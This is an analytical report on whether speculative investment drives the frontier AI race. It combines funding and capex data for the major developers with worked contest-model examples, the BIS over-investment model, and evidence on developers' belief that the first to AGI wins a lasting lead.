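# Does Abundant Speculative Capital Speed Up the Frontier AI Race?

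## Background: the developers, the money and the two explanations

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The main American-owned developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Investors and parent companies have increased their funding for this work every year since 2023. In 2026, four large technology companies together expect to spend over $700 billion, mostly on data centres.

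People often describe the developers as racing each other. One possible explanation is that investors give them billions and expect results, so they build bigger models sooner than they otherwise would. Another is that the developers would race anyway, and investors are funding an ambition that already existed. Their leaders may think that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human cognitive work, will take most of the value and perhaps most of the power.

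If money sets the pace of AI development, more expensive credit or a stock-market crash would slow it, but if belief sets the pace, a crash would mostly change who funds it.

### How the developers pay for their work

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells shares privately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists a $40 billion round in March 2025, and KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) records another $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026.
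- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also sells shares privately. It raised $30 billion in that same quarter and $65 billion in the next, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026).
- Google DeepMind draws on its parent, Alphabet, whose operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash in 2025, by the count in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.
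- Meta pays mainly out of its advertising business, though outside investors own 80% of its big data-centre project in Louisiana.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion privately in early 2026 and is now part of SpaceX, whose stock-market listing that spring raised $75 billion.
- In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun each raised at least $1 billion privately in the second quarter of 2026, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance build models inside large internet businesses. State "guidance funds" also put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies of every kind between 2000 and 2023.

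Amazon and Microsoft belong in the picture too, because they rent computing to the developers and own stakes in some of them.

Speculative capital is money that people supply in the hope of a much higher valuation later, or of some distant payoff, rather than because of present cash flow. The term is not a criticism, since such bets sometimes pay off. OpenAI's and Anthropic's share sales fit the definition, even though both companies have real customers. Stanford HAI puts their annualised revenue at about $25 billion and $19 billion respectively by early 2026, against computing bills of $16.3 billion and $6.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet's reinvested search profits don't fit, because Alphabet can spend them without persuading any outsider. Alphabet's bonds fall in between, because the data centres they fund may be a gamble, but the search business can provide the money to repay lenders.

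So for most of the period Google DeepMind and Meta hardly needed speculative capital, but that is changing. The research group Epoch AI compared the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle earn from operations with the cash they spend on data centres, chips and other equipment (capital expenditure, or "capex"). From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, operating cash grew about 23% a year and capex about 70%. If those trends hold, capex will overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies can raise capex further only by running down savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

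Epoch's trend lines had capex overtaking operating cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. Both companies reached that point sooner. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, and Alphabet's included a European Commission fine and an unusual inventory bill. But over twelve months the combined free cash flow of those three companies and Microsoft fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that SpaceX also burned cash. Some of these companies now want to borrow or raise more. A rich parent company still protects a developer from shifts in investor sentiment, but less than it did in 2024.

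### How much money, and on what terms

The data firms Crunchbase and Quid both count private investment in AI companies but get quite different totals. TechBriefly (2026) gives Crunchbase's yearly figures up to 2025. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from BeInCrypto's *AI Absorbs $242 Billion in Q1 Venture Funding* (2026). For the second quarter, SiliconANGLE reports that AI took more than 70% of a $205 billion total, or at least $143 billion. Stanford HAI uses Quid's series. The capex column is based on Charles Fitzgerald's blog Platformonomics, whose *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) gives the 2023 figure.

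| Year | Private AI funding (Crunchbase) | Private AI investment (Quid) | Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $65 billion | $104 billion | $155 billion |
| 2024 | $114 billion | $151 billion | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $211 billion | $345 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | about $385 billion (January–June) | – | over $515 billion (January–September); $720–740 billion expected for the year |

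Adding the columns together can count the same dollars twice, for example when OpenAI raises money and pays it to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft builds a data centre to supply that computing.

The capex column is also too broad, since it includes Amazon's warehouses and lorries, and its figures depend on accounting choices. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*, which counts only cash payments, gets $376 billion for the same four companies in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds Oracle, includes new finance leases (long rentals that work much like loans) and gets nearly $500 billion. Epoch AI points out that the companies don't disclose how much of these totals goes to AI.

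The private totals differ because the firms define "AI company" and "private investment" differently, but Crunchbase and Quid agree that the yearly total more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion, over half of the total for all AI companies.

"Abundant" describes the terms open to AI companies in particular, not capital in general. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which relies on a third data firm, puts total venture investment at $427 billion in 2025, about 47% below its 2021 peak. AI's share of it had doubled since 2022, from 30% to 61%. Founders with good ideas outside AI found capital rather scarce in 2025.

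What developers gave up in return for the money matters more here than how much they raised, because a large total might only mean that they asked for more. OpenAI's $40 billion round valued the company at $300 billion with the new money included, so the buyers got about 13% of it. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 for about 7%. Lenders have been keen too, offering Alphabet ten times the sum it wanted for a 100-year bond. None of this proves that the money was too cheap, since investors might be paying high prices because the prospects are excellent.

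In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which coordinates the world's central banks, compared the AI boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, both of which ended in recession. It stopped short of calling the boom a bubble, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. Whether there is a bubble depends on whether today's prices exceed what future profits will justify, and that may take a decade to find out. This report doesn't need to settle the question, because developers can buy the same chips whether or not their investors turn out to be right, so any effect the money has on their behavior happens now. The question does matter for how long the money lasts, since the BIS warns that disappointing returns could make financing dry up suddenly.

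### What counts as racing

A developer is racing when it spends more, moves faster or accepts more risk than it would if its rivals were not doing the same. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what OpenAI, for example, would have done in a world without Google.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. If he is right, even a company with no competitors would build data centres as fast as it could to meet that demand. Google's capex serves Search, YouTube and cloud customers as well as the training of new models, and the company doesn't report how much goes to each. Capex is therefore a poor measure of racing, and four other measures are better.

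Entry is the number of new companies that try to build frontier models. The supply of capital should have its most direct effect on entry, since a start-up has no profits to spend.

Release cadence is the time between one major model and the next from the same developer. Shorter gaps look like haste, but they can also come from better tools or releasing small improvements under new names.

Training-run scale is the amount of computation used to train a single model. It depends heavily on budgets, but runs would grow somewhat even on a fixed budget because chips improve every year.

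Time spent on safety testing is the period before release in which a developer's staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. By this measure, a company races by shortening that period, which it can do without spending more money. Automated tests make the measure harder to interpret because they can do in a day what once took a team weeks.

No single one of these settles much. They are more useful together, partly because money might push them in different directions.

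### What the explanations predict

The first explanation, capital as accelerant, is that developers always want to go faster than they can afford to. A financing constraint, the limit on what investors and lenders will supply, holds them back, and they speed up when it loosens. In an indirect version, a company that could always afford to race starts doing so only because a newly funded rival has appeared.

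The other explanation is that developers believe there is a decisive prize. On this view, they decide how hard to compete based on what they think winning is worth, then raise the money. The prize could be market dominance rather than AGI. According to Lichtenberg, the BIS thinks the big technology companies are all making the same bet because they expect only a handful of firms to dominate the market, and its economists use a contest model to show how such a bet can leave the whole sector worse off. In the model, rivals spend money they can't recover to compete for a prize only some will win.

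The companies' statements to shareholders are more ordinary. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's and Google's presentations of their results for the third quarter of 2026 and found none. This is some evidence that those two companies don't hold the grander forms of the belief, but executives have good reason to talk only about revenue when addressing Wall Street.

The yearly totals can't distinguish between these explanations. Investors and founders read the same forecasts and talk to each other, so when belief in a huge prize grows, funding grows with it, and spending rises under either explanation. The explanations lead to different predictions when funding is scarce.

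The two explanations imply different responses to tighter funding, which may have begun when technology shares fell in the autumn of 2026. If abundant capital speeds up the race, training runs should stop growing, releases should become less frequent and the weaker companies should give up, with the sharpest changes at developers that depend on outside money. If belief drives the race, developers should protect their largest training runs, cut nearly everything else first and turn to whoever still has money, such as governments or chip suppliers.

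The two explanations make different predictions about developers with no outside investors to please. None fits that description perfectly, but Alphabet and Meta came close until recently because they could pay for everything themselves. The simple accelerant story predicts that such companies race less than venture-funded ones, while the belief story predicts no difference.

The early record suggests that cash alone doesn't start a race. Platformonomics notes that Meta and Amazon's cloud business both cut capex in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, and that Google's capex took more than a year to accelerate. All three had plenty of money. By 2025, though, Meta was putting 44% of its revenue into capex, the highest share of the four big spenders. So a company can spend at that rate without speculative capital of its own. This doesn't show that Meta would have spent as much without OpenAI's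 investors, and under the indirect version of the accelerant explanation, it wouldn't have.

In the remaining case, money is scarce. If abundant capital is the accelerant, there should be few entrants, small training runs and a widening gap behind the leaders. Developers who believe in a decisive prize should try anyway and look for cheaper methods. China is the obvious but imperfect test. Private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but that comparison leaves out the Chinese state's guidance funds.

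A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that capital relieves pressure on developers. A developer that will run out of cash in nine months has to ship something impressive before then, whether or not safety testing is finished, while one with five years of money in the bank can wait. If this survival pressure is what makes developers hurry, tighter funding should shorten safety testing, and developers with rich parent companies should be the most patient.

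These predictions are the opposite of the accelerant story's for safety testing, but not for training-run scale, since even a patient company may use a large budget to train a larger model. Abundant capital could therefore lead to both larger models and longer testing.

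## When money limits a race: a contest model with budgets

The BIS's contest model is an elaborate version of a standard one in economics. The standard version can represent both explanations of the AI race, because one number in it stands for how much developers think winning is worth and another can stand for how much investors will let them spend. It is also simple enough to solve by hand.

### The contest without a budget

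Suppose that n firms compete for a prize worth V. Firm i buys an amount of computing, x_i, at a cost of c per unit. Its expected profit is

`V · x_i / (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) − c · x_i`

The fraction is firm i's computing divided by the total for all firms. It can mean the firm's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of a divided prize. A firm that cares only about its average profit behaves the same way in both cases. The last term is the cost of the firm's computing, which it pays whether it wins or loses.

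Each firm keeps buying until one more unit brings in no more than it costs. Write X for the total that all the firms buy. One more unit raises firm i's expected winnings by V(X − x_i)/X², which shrinks as the firm buys more. If the firms are all alike, each buys the same amount x, so X is nx and X − x_i is (n − 1)x. The gain from one more unit is then (n − 1)V/(n²x). Setting that equal to c and rearranging gives the amount each firm wants to buy:

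`x* = (n − 1)V / (n²c)`

So a firm wants more computing when the prize is larger and less when computing is more expensive. With more rivals, each firm wants less, but the total they want rises.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 billion, and computing costs $1 billion per unit. Each firm wants to buy (2 − 1) × 100 / (4 × 1) = 25 units. It wins $50 billion on average, pays $25 billion and keeps $25 billion. If both agreed to buy only 1 unit, each would still win $50 billion on average but would keep $49 billion. The agreement wouldn't hold without enforcement, though, because if one firm stuck to 1 unit, the other could buy 9, win 90% of the prize on average and keep $81 billion. Most of the spending is therefore racing, because neither firm would buy 25 units if the other didn't.

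### Adding a limit on spending

Now suppose that investors and lenders will let each firm spend only 10. At that level, one more unit of computing would bring in 2.5 and cost 1, so both firms would buy more if they could. If investors raise the limit to 25, each firm spends 2.5 times as much. If they raise it to 100, each firm still spends 25, because neither wants to spend more.

A larger prize doesn't change how much a firm spends if it is already at its limit. If V doubles to 200, each firm wants to spend 50, but with a limit of 10 it still spends 10. The table shows each firm's spending for several combinations of prize and limit.

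| Limit on each firm | Prize of 100 (each wants 25) | Prize of 200 (each wants 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 50 |

With a prize of 100 and a spending limit of 10, doubling the prize adds nothing to each firm's spending, raising the limit to 50 adds 15, and doing both adds 40. Belief sets how much a firm wants to spend, finance sets how much it can spend, and the firm spends whichever is smaller. Because the two are complements, it is more useful to ask which one is limiting a particular developer at a particular time than which one drives the race.

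In the model's terms, Meta and Amazon's cloud business were below their budget limits when they cut capex in 2023. They would have spent more only if they had changed their view of what they could win, or if their rivals had acted differently. By 2026, budget limits had begun to constrain the large companies. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expected AI firms' investment needs to push them from operating cash to debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks). The firms had reason to borrow because they wanted to spend more than they earned, and borrowing raises the limit.

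The extra money leaves the firms worse off as a group. With a limit of 10, each expects a profit of 40. With a limit of 25, each expects 25, because both spend more and their odds of winning stay the same. Yet each firm's investors have good reason to give it more. If one firm gets extra money while its rival stays at 10, it will spend about 22. Its expected profit will rise from 40 to 47, and its rival's expected profit will fall to about 22. Investors who all reason this way will fund a race that leaves them worse off on average, even if none of them has made a mistake.

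The same arithmetic covers the indirect version of the accelerant explanation, in which a rich company speeds up because a newly funded rival has appeared. Suppose one firm has as much money as it wants to spend. If its rival can spend only 1, the rich firm spends 9. If the rival can spend 4, the rich firm spends 16, and if the rival can spend 25, the rich firm also spends 25. Money for a start-up can therefore nearly triple the spending of an incumbent whose own finances haven't changed. But most of the increase comes while the rival's budget is still small. Raising that budget from 16 to 25 raises the rich firm's spending only from 24 to 25. If the model is a fair guide, OpenAI's first few billion dollars raised Google's spending more than its latest hundred billion did.

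If the unit cost of computing, c, falls by half instead, each firm wants to buy 50 units rather than 25, but its bill is still 25, because each firm's total outlay, (n − 1)V/n², does not depend on c. A firm with a limit of 10 also gets twice as much computing for the same money. Training runs can therefore double in size without developers spending more or investors providing more money.

The cost of a unit of computing includes the return a firm owes on the money that pays for it. If investors require a 25% return, a unit priced at 1 costs the firm 1.25. Each of the two firms then spends 20 on computing and owes its investors another 5. If investors require no return, each spends 25 on computing. So cheaper capital speeds up even a firm that hasn't reached its budget limit, though much less than lifting a tight limit does.

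### When new firms can enter

The model so far takes the number of firms as given. Suppose instead that any firm can enter the race by paying a fixed cost F. For an AI developer, F would cover hiring a research team, building a first cluster of chips and staying in business until it has a competitive model.

Each of n equal firms wins V/n on average and spends (n − 1)V/n², which leaves V/n² before the fixed cost F. New firms keep joining as long as this is more than F, so entry stops when n is about the square root of V/F.

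With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 4 per firm, five firms enter. Each spends 16 on computing, for a total of 80. If the fixed cost falls to 1, ten firms enter and the total rises to 90, but each firm spends only 9. Fixed costs add 20 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the firms' combined spending equals the prize of 100 in both.

These results show more racing by some measures and less by others. Entry doubles and total spending rises a little, but if each firm puts its computing into one large training run, the largest run shrinks by almost half. If instead the prize V rises from 100 to 400 while the fixed cost stays at 4, the number of firms again goes from five to ten, but each now spends 36. So easier entry on its own should produce many smaller developers. It can't explain why individual companies such as Meta and Alphabet have spent so much more each year since 2023. In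 this model, that requires a prize that looks bigger or looser spending limits.

Investors can also keep firms out. A founder who can't raise the fixed cost F can't enter, however large the prize looks. Suppose F is 4 and investors will back only two firms, but generously. Each firm then spends 25, compared with 16 when five firms compete, while total spending falls from 80 to 50. Scarce venture capital could therefore slow the race overall but lead to larger training runs at the companies that get funded.

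### How high valuations can raise the prize

The table treats the prize and the limit as separate, but the same investors influence both. Suppose the prize is 100 and arrives in ten years. It is worth about 39 today to investors who require a return of 10% a year, and about 61 to investors who will accept 5%. With two firms, this lower required return raises the amount each wants to spend from about 10 to about 15, even if nobody's views about AI change.

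BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift of this kind among the largest American companies. Investors have accepted less compensation for risk since the pandemic, and share prices imply faster long-term earnings growth than even some of the technology firms have achieved. This evidence is about listed companies, though, and may not apply to a private share sale by OpenAI or Anthropic.

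High valuations can also become part of the prize. Founders, employees and early investors may be able to sell their shares at a good price long before anyone knows who has won. A developer that takes the lead for six months can raise its next round on better terms, even if the lead doesn't last. For the company's owners, V then includes what later investors will pay as well as the profits from AI. Some of the "belief" that drives spending is then belief about other investors, and would fade if the market fell.

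This makes it hard to infer developers' beliefs from their spending. If two firms each spend 10 and neither has reached its limit, the formula implies a prize of 40. If both are at their limits, the prize could be 40 or 4,000. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer expectations from spending with a different model, in which the economy has rare jumps in productivity. They find that productivity in the AI sector would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 to match the growth in investment they project through 2027. This is a useful check on the optimism behind the spending, but firms in a contest can also spend heavily because they fear losing to each other, so the same spending is compatible with more modest hopes for the technology.

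### The BIS model

*The AI investment race*, a July BIS working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), presents a much fuller contest model of the AI boom, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions. They invest too much because each counts revenue taken from rivals as a gain, although for the economy as a whole that revenue is only transferred between firms. In the two-firm example, the firms together spend 50 competing for a prize that is worth 100 however much they spend. Real data centres also produce something useful, so the efficient level of investment isn't zero. Rungcharoenkitkul measures over-investment against the technology's returns to society.

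The model is dynamic, meaning firms choose when to invest as well as how much. In the simple contest, moving first gains nothing, because if one firm commits to 25, the other's best reply is still 25. Firms hurry only if a head start brings some advantage of its own, such as customers who don't switch later. They then commit money before they know what the technology will earn.

A small variation on the example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be 200 or nothing. If both firms wait to find out, each spends 50 if the prize is 200 and nothing otherwise. If they commit beforehand, each spends 25 regardless. Each firm spends 25 on average either way, but firms that commit early have a 50% chance of owning equipment that cost 25 and that no one needs. This fits Rungcharoenkitkul's finding that the rush to invest early makes a bust more likely.

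Under ordinary investment theory, firms should wait when so much is uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) examines the same puzzle for governments. The United States and China are speeding up their AI investment although both acknowledge that AGI could end in catastrophe. Tan's explanation is also a race model, a "preemption game" in which a player that waits risks letting its rival reach AGI first.

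AI chips and data centres are specialised, so a firm in trouble has few possible buyers for them, and most of those buyers are likely to be in trouble too. Prices then collapse in what economists call a fire sale. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the resulting losses grow with the amount firms have borrowed.

Debt can also change how hard firms compete. *The AI investment race* cites a 1986 article by James Brander and Tracy Lewis on limited liability, the rule that a failed company's owners don't have to repay its debts with their own money. Suppose that each firm in the two-firm contest borrows everything it spends and repays only if it wins the whole prize. If lenders charge nothing extra for that risk, each firm wants to spend 33, up from 25. But lenders lose everything on half of these loans, so to break even they must make the winner repay twice what it borrowed. If they set that rate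 in advance, each firm wants to spend only about 17. Debt therefore speeds up the race when lenders underestimate the risk, and slows it when they charge for the risk in full. Aldasoro and colleagues noted in January 2026 that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets, which suggests that lenders were more cautious than shareholders.

The model also includes circular stakes. A large cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying computing from it, so some of the investment comes back as revenue. Rungcharoenkitkul found in a network analysis that such ties could let trouble at one firm spread to others, especially when the network is concentrated among a few firms.

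The effect of circular stakes on the pace of the race is less clear. If the developer could spend only 10, the cloud company's money lets it spend more, and the race speeds up. But if the developer already had all the money it wanted and the cloud company also builds its own models, a 20% stake in the developer gives the cloud company less reason to beat it. In the two-firm contest, such a stake reduces the cloud company's own spending from 25 to about 20 and hardly changes the developer's.

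Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the model by choosing numbers that match company accounts and disclosed deals. Under cautious assumptions, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. If demand for AI is less elastic, meaning that customers don't buy much more when prices fall, firms invest about three times the efficient amount. This is likely because extra data centres then do little good, while firms still have strong reason to compete for market share. Of every $150 billion invested, $50 billion would be excess in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

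The BIS used the same contest model in its annual report to examine how the sector would fare at different levels of AI capex between 2025 and 2030, from about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. It measured this as revenue minus capex and debt payments. The more the firms spend, the less is left for the sector as a whole. The result could be negative if productivity falls short by half and some of the financing deals fail.

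Neither result measures the effect of abundant capital. In *The AI investment race*, firms over-invest because they are competing with each other, and debt and circular stakes mainly make the boom more fragile. Firms that funded all their investment from profits would have the same motive to over-invest. The model therefore supports the belief explanation for the size of the spending more than the accelerant explanation, although firms can act on that motive only if someone provides the money.

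The factor of 1.5 may understate how much spending rivalry causes. It compares investment with the efficient amount, which is what would be best for society, but a developer with no rivals might invest less than that to keep its prices high.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The BIS model assumes that a few firms will get most of the market. In its annual report, the BIS says only that the race may be partly due to firms' perception that this will happen. Calibration can't test the model's assumption, because a company's accounts don't record what it expects to win. The factor of 1.5 is an estimate of how much firms over-invest if they are in such a contest, and isn't evidence that they are in one.

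The standard formula also assumes that a firm with twice its rival's computing gets two-thirds of the prize. If computing were more decisive, and twice as much brought 80% of the prize, each firm would want to spend 50 instead of 25, and together they would spend as much as the prize is worth. If twice the computing brought only 59%, each would want to spend 12.5. Methods that let a developer keep up with less computing move the contest towards this last case.

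The size of the prize may change too. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that widespread automation could shrink the consumer market that rewards AI innovation, since workers who lose their income buy less. A developer that expected this would want to spend less today, though it might not care if it hoped for power rather than sales.

The simple contest also assumes that firms can buy as much computing as they like at a constant price, but the BIS reports growing shortages of advanced chips, electricity and grid equipment. Suppose that only 20 units of computing exist. With a spending limit of 10 each, the two firms buy 10 units each at a price of 1. When investors raise the limit to 25, the firms bid the price up to 2.5 and still get 10 units each. The chip makers collect the extra money, and no model arrives any sooner. Higher prices encourage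 suppliers to build more factories and power stations, so the money would eventually speed up the race, perhaps after several years. Until then, spending figures overstate how much faster the race has become. The BIS adds that shortages can cause over-investment, since firms sign long contracts to secure computing before their rivals do.

Firms make no choice about safety in either the simple contest or the BIS model, so we can't use them to work out whether a firm with more money would test its AI models for longer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market.

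## The belief that the first to AGI wins everything

In the contest model, the size of the prize depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. Suppose the leading developer earns an extra $10 billion a year. If its rivals catch up after a year, the lead is worth about $10 billion. If they never catch up, and investors require a 10% annual return, the lead is worth $100 billion, and each of two firms would want to spend ten times as much to get it. So for belief to explain the race, developers have to expect an early lead to last, not just expect AI to be valuable.

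### Why an early lead might last

The best-known argument relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds their successors. The developer with the best model also has the best artificial researchers, so it improves its models faster than its rivals do, which gives it even better researchers.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's model is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. But suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. When the leader completes its second doubling, its model is twice as capable as the rival's. When it completes its fourth, less than five months later, its model is nearly five times as capable. The rival is still only six months behind, and it will catch up if progress levels off. For the lead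 to be permanent, the leader must use those six months to keep the rival from following.

Anthropic made a version of this argument to prospective shareholders in November 2026, in a video that Willison (2026) transcribed. Co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a developer train the same model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units do the work of 100. Multipliers stack, so a second one of the same size would make 100 units do the work of 1,600. A rival with twice as many chips but one fewer multiplier would have half the effective computing. Brown called the advantage hard to replicate and expected Claude to find multipliers by itself as the company approaches recursive self-improvement.

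Economies of scale could also protect a leader. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer and can spend more on the next model. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill fell from 160% of its revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's IPO prospectus. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes two self-reinforcing loops, one that improves Claude as more people use it and another that pays for further research.

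Customers may also provide data, since developers can learn from their use where a model fails. And a company that has built its software and habits around one model may not want to switch.

For governments, the prize is also military. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for a national race, then argues against it. The central claim in that case is that AGI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate everyone else. The argument is that AGI would do most of the work in an economy, and that the resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Without such an advantage, the race would have no winner, just as countries compete over GDP without any of them winning, and a country that fell behind could catch up later.

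Their reconstruction is a prisoner's dilemma. If neither of two countries races, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also makes catastrophe more likely, including for the winner. If that risk lowers every payoff from racing by 1.5, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 each country gets when neither races. Racing against a rival that races is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 from holding back. Each country then wants to race only if it expects the other to. A country or company that doesn't think the prize is worth the risk could still race because it believes its rival thinks it is.

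### Belief before the money

OpenAI's founders talked about AGI in these terms when they had very little money. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In September 2017 another founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that he and his colleagues shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, but that the company structure Musk wanted could give Musk the same kind of control. Their concern about who would control AGI suggests they expected it to bring far more power than an ordinary product would.

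In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

Abundant capital can't have created this belief at OpenAI, because OpenAI didn't have much. OpenAI later said that Musk gave it less than $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million. Google, the rival it feared, paid for research out of advertising profits.

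The same emails also show that belief wasn't enough without money. In December 2018 Musk told the founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that they needed billions a year immediately. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In the contest model's terms, OpenAI's belief made it want to spend far more than its spending limit, and it sped up when Microsoft raised that limit.

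Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, stated this belief directly in a 2023 investor pitch that TechCrunch obtained. It claimed that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. Anthropic wanted about $1 billion over 18 months for its next model. The pitch is weaker evidence than the emails because the claim gave investors a reason to commit money immediately instead of waiting.

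### Companies that could pay for themselves

In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of under-investing in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said on the *Access* podcast that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw more risk in being too cautious. Both men were defending their spending to shareholders, some of whom wanted less of it, rather than trying to raise money from venture investors.

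They gave different reasons, though. Pichai pointed out that Google could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in its business, which is a good reason to build too much rather than too little and requires no belief in AGI. Zuckerberg argued that if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrived sooner than expected, a company that had built too slowly would be unprepared for what he considered the most important technology.

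Zuckerberg's argument doesn't require much confidence that superintelligence will arrive. Suppose Meta would waste $200 billion by building if it doesn't arrive, and lose $1 trillion by not building if it does. Building is the better bet whenever the chance of superintelligence is above one in six. An executive who thinks the winner-take-all story is probably false may therefore still race.

### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's prospectus

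Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, read Anthropic's prospectus closely when it came out in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concluded that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. His paraphrase goes further than the passages journalists have quoted. In one of these, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic wrote that its models produce a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research.

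In early November, Anthropic added a stronger warning that it might imminently reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*. It based the warning on internal estimates for future models and had not judged any current model to be over the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had once failed to notice a large speed-up in its research in time, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

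In the same filing, Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude to be able to design and build new generations of models safely without meaningful human supervision. The people still in the loop it hopes to close would probably slow it down, and a rival that left them out might go faster. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supports a pause only if several leading labs in several countries stop on the same terms. This condition fits a belief that falling behind alone would be harmful.

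It is hard to know how much weight to give these passages. Almost every company warns prospective shareholders that competitors may beat it, and lawyers prefer to include too many warnings rather than too few. 凤凰网 noted that sceptics also argue a prospectus is partly an advertisement. The warning that a company's product may soon improve itself is unusual because some buyers would pay more for the shares on that basis.

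### Whether leads have lasted so far

Leads in AI haven't lasted long. OpenAI had the most famous product and a large head start, yet by June 2026 Anthropic had passed it in several areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that month that this lead could be brief too, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion. In the third quarter, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 45%, and users had disliked several of its models.

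Customers seem willing to move as well. ChatGPT's share of visits to the leading AI sites fell from 66% in July 2025 to 50% in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by the news site Parameter. Businesses may find switching even easier. Anthropic billed about 83% of its 2025 revenue by usage, so many customers could send their next task to another company's model without cancelling a subscription. On the other hand, Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as in the base period, which shows that they liked the product but not whether they would stay if a rival's became better.

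Imitation costs much less than discovery. Rivals can hire a leader's staff, read its published research or train on its models' answers (distillation). DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders with much less money. But recursive self-improvement could widen a leader's lead even if rivals copy just as quickly. Suppose a developer's discoveries make its computing four times as effective each year, and rivals copy each discovery after six months. The developer then has twice its rivals' effective computing. If AI systems that do research raise the yearly gain to sixteenfold and copying still takes six months, the lead grows to fourfold.

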